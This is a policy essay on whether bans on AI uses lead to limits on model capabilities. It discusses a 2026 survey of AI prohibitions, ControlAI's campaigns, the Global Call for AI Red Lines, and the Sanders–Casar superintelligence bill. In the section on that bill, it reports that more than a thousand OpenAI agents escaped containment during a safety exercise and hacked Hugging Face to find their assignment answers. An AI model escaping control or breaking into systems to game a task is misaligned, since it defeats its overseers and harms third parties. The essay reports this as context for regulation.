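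## Have bans on uses led to limits on the most capable AI models?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not stop a company from building a model with a particular ability. A capability limit would, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI tend to want that kind of rule most. Bans on uses have so far led to something like a capability limit only for sexual images, where Minnesota and the European Union now hold toolmakers responsible for what their systems can produce. The campaigns to limit the most capable models mostly did not grow out of bans on uses.

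### Why governments rarely ban a capability

The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied ban uses of general-purpose AI nearly four times as often as they ban capabilities. The two kinds of ban also differ in force:

| | Bans on a use | Bans on a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 24 |
| Share in binding law | About half | A fifth |
| Share with a stated way to detect a breach | About half | Two fifths |
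| Where most of them are | EU, Brazil, Taiwan | United Arab Emirates, Australia, India |

Across the whole survey, which also covers risk assessment, testing and incident reporting, only 22% of the 382 provisions are binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil.

Schwab and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how much existing law each kind of ban can build on. The 127 prohibitions cluster around manipulation, children's safety and human rights. In these fields, older laws already forbid the conduct, specify who must comply and provide an enforcer, so a legislature can cover the AI version with an amendment. Capability bans have no such precedent in domestic AI law. A government that wants to forbid models able to help design a pathogen has to define the offence, devise the test and set up an inspector all at once.

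This explanation may also account for why use bans rarely lead to rules on the gravest risks. Making a nerve agent is already a crime almost everywhere, so banning the use of AI to make one would add little. Only a limit on the model itself would add much, and governments have almost no practice writing such limits. Among the 127 prohibitions, Schwab and colleagues found only one on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking ability.

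The survey shows little sign that places with many use bans also have more duties on developers, as they should if such bans tended to produce rules for models. Only the EU and South Korea tie a duty to a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it. The EU passed its bans and its model duties in the same Act, and South Korea's general AI law has no list of forbidden practices. Brazil has 14 prohibitions but no binding duty on developers to assess or test their models. Peru and Switzerland have only prohibitions.

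These figures describe the law as of July 30, 2026, so they cannot show which rule came first. The survey also leaves out the United States, China and all defence and national security rules, so it may miss some capability limits.

In one small case, a ban on uses did lead to independent testing, which a limit on AI capabilities would also need. In 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own regulations, banned certain commercial uses of AI unless companies met set conditions. In 2026 it added a certification scheme under which accredited outsiders check whether companies meet those conditions. The testers examine the systems that companies deploy rather than the models underneath.

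### ControlAI's move from deepfakes to superintelligence

ControlAI, a British group that won the support of 64 UK legislators for a deepfake ban, campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. Since March 2025 it has campaigned against superintelligence, which it describes as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) already proposed rules for companies as well as users. It asked governments to make creating and spreading deepfakes a crime, let victims sue, and hold every company in the supply chain liable. Developers would have had to show that they had stopped their models from producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users could not easily get around the safeguards, and that the training data contained no illegal material. The first of these duties is a limit on model capabilities, and it was part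 of a ban that 86% of people in the UK supported, according to polling that ControlAI cited.

The British Parliament has not adopted that part of ControlAI's proposal. It has since criminalised creating fake intimate images without consent, but Schwab and colleagues found that none of the UK's 12 binding provisions on general-purpose AI imposes a duty on the model's provider. The EU's nudification ban comes much closer to what ControlAI asked for, since it penalises suppliers that lack adequate safeguards. The Grok scandal explains that ban better than the British campaign, which had ended 18 months earlier.

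ControlAI does not appear to have published how many of the 64 went on to support the superintelligence campaign. Andrea Miotti, its founder and chief executive, says more than 130 lawmakers publicly support its campaigns that explicitly mention the risk of extinction. Even if all 64 supported these campaigns too, they would make up less than half of that total. The real overlap is probably much smaller. Miotti has written of the superintelligence campaign that "In the UK, we started from 0", and the general election of July 2024 replaced about half the House of Commons just after the deepfake campaign ended.

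Miotti credits the group's growth to a repeatable method of briefing lawmakers, which new staff without political connections can learn. Miotti was answering questions about a plan to spend $50 million a year, and so had a reason to stress the method over any supporters inherited from earlier work. But the same answer describes support for one demand spreading between countries, since ControlAI's staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could tell lawmakers that dozens of their British counterparts had already signed. This kind of spillover is different from support for a deepfake ban turning into support for a ban on superintelligence.

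Before its campaign against deepfakes, ControlAI spent November and December 2023 trying to stop the EU from exempting foundation models (large general-purpose models) from the AI Act. A member of the team later said on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, that the group ran its early, short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". The same person gave the deepfake campaign as an example of work the group would not repeat.

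That suggests a popular campaign can keep an organisation going until it is able to work on something harder, even if the ban doesn't pass. Any popular campaign could provide this benefit, so it is weak support for the idea that deepfake laws make limits on models more likely.

ControlAI now limits its message to superintelligence. Miotti says this is deliberate, partly because the group does not want to strengthen a general movement against technology.

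### The honesty objection

One critic on LessWrong argued that the deepfake campaign was misleading. The critic thought it used cherry-picked statistics to exaggerate the harm, and guessed that ControlAI's real purpose was to slow AI development. The critic also argued that, without the risk of extinction, heavy regulation of AI to stop deepfakes would fail any cost-benefit test. If ControlAI privately agreed, it was asking legislators to support a policy for a reason it considered insufficient.

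The complaint about statistics is partly justified. ControlAI reported on its policy page that sexual deepfakes had risen by more than 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. A legislator can't tell from these percentages how many victims there were, and even a small increase can look dramatic as a percentage when the starting number is very low.

The ControlAI team member denied that the campaign had misled anyone, arguing that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft easier and that most people find non-consensual sexual images abhorrent whatever they believe about extinction. Miotti answered a broader charge, that ControlAI's leaders blur extinction risk with other issues, by listing their public statements. In September 2023, three months before the deepfake campaign began, Miotti's colleague Connor Leahy spoke about extinction risk at the House of Lords.

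ControlAI's reply is more convincing about the harm of deepfakes than about the group's motive. Grok later showed how much damage an image tool could do in days. Somebody can also sincerely want a deepfake ban while hoping it will slow AI down. But the campaign's policy page did not mention extinction, so a legislator who read only that page would not have learned what the group feared most, though a quick search would have revealed it.

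The objection is tactical as well as ethical. A campaign will ask the legislators who backed its narrow ban to support the wider rule, and some of them will feel used if they discover that the ban was part of an undisclosed plan. Opponents can also quote the plan. A group can avoid this by saying at the start that it wants both, but it may then lose supporters who want only the ban.

ControlAI's team now makes a similar complaint about some AI safety organisations, including groups that test models. It accuses them of avoiding the subject of extinction because they think it unwise to raise. Another commenter, who was also glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, replied that nobody yet knows whether supporting better tests is more effective than demanding an immediate moratorium on superintelligence.

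### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for both kinds of ban at once, rather than one before the other. The Future Society, the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence led the call. They define a red line as a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Their examples include mass surveillance, which is a use. Their workshops have since produced agreement on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and autonomous weapons.

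Proposing limits on uses and capabilities together could help a campaign. A government that cares mainly about children's safety might accept a limit on dangerous models as part of a package, much as the EU's bans passed as part of its general AI law. Combining them could also slow everything down, because negotiators would have to settle the hardest item before the easiest could be adopted.

Schwab and colleagues concluded that existing national bans largely could not supply the text for such an agreement. Only 43% of the 127 prohibitions fall within the six areas. The EU's bans on scraping faces, sorting people by biometric data and live face scanning by police fall outside these areas, although they are part of the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the survey.

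Governments also describe the same danger in incompatible ways. On loss of control:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that hurt or deceive people autonomously.
- An Australian state, New South Wales, has an assessment framework with limits on self-replication and a requirement for real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.
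- The EU's code of practice asks developers not to proceed when the risk is too high.

A negotiator looking for common wording would find no threshold that any two of them share.

The Call set the end of 2026 as its deadline for an international agreement. With less than four weeks left, governments do not appear to have reached one. The parties to the CCW have just given themselves two more years to discuss autonomous weapons, the area with the longest history of talks.

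A workshop in February 2026 listed what enforceable red lines would need: agreed thresholds, a way to verify compliance and a coalition of governments. Some means of verification already exist. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test leading models before release, but only by arrangement with the developers, who often allow them only days. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. None of these bodies has the job of watching for breaches of a ban.

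Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could fix this domestically, without waiting for a treaty, by attaching legal consequences to the tests they already run. That seems a more direct way to limit capabilities than banning another use, because enforcing a limit requires someone who can measure the capability and stop a model's release.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a capability limit on a much larger scale. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced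 AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

The ban also covers systems with "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, however those systems are used. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, reports that the bill lists six such traits and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

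The sponsors did not present the bill as the next step after bans on uses. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites no ban on deepfakes, facial recognition or any other use of AI. It relies instead on recent accidents and on pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause if their technology outran their safeguards. In the best-known accident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The announcement also compares the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years in prison with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

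Senator Bernie Sanders had used similar arguments for a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, supported the bill by citing the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, as well as industry leaders who said they would like to slow down.

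Both sponsors had been involved with narrow bans before. Sanders called for a ban on police use of facial recognition in 2019, when he was running for president, and Casar sat on the Austin City Council when it barred the city from using facial recognition in June 2020. Their later move to a ban on a capability is consistent with a wedge effect, but progressives who distrust both the police and large technology companies would probably have supported each measure without the other. The accidents of summer 2026 also explain the timing much better than a council vote six years earlier.

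Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw products already on sale. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to do this. That might work for some traits, but the ability to speed up AI research is hard to separate from the ability to write good software, which many customers pay for. Bans on uses usually avoid this problem because they leave the product on the market and punish only certain uses of it.

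Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Use bans seldom face that objection, since a country that outlaws fake nudes does not fall behind one that allows them. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would tell the government to seek agreements with other countries, but passing deepfake laws does little to prepare a legislator to answer the objection.

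Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill. Cappelletti also described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

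### The narrower proposal

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes.

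Casar started with a sweeping bill and then looked for a smaller one that could pass, the reverse of the order that supporters of narrow bans expect. When asked how the smaller ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

Congress could write a skinny bill that, like the larger bill, forbids any model that can automate AI research. That would again threaten products on the market. Or it could forbid companies to let AI systems design and train their successors without human approval. This second version would ban a use, like San Francisco's ban on police face scanning.

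The use version would be easier to defend against Reason's objection but harder to enforce, because the forbidden work would happen on a company's own computers, with no victim to report it. Someone would have to inspect the laboratories and decide how much human approval is enough. The larger bill creates a department that could do that, but a skinny bill might well leave out the department.
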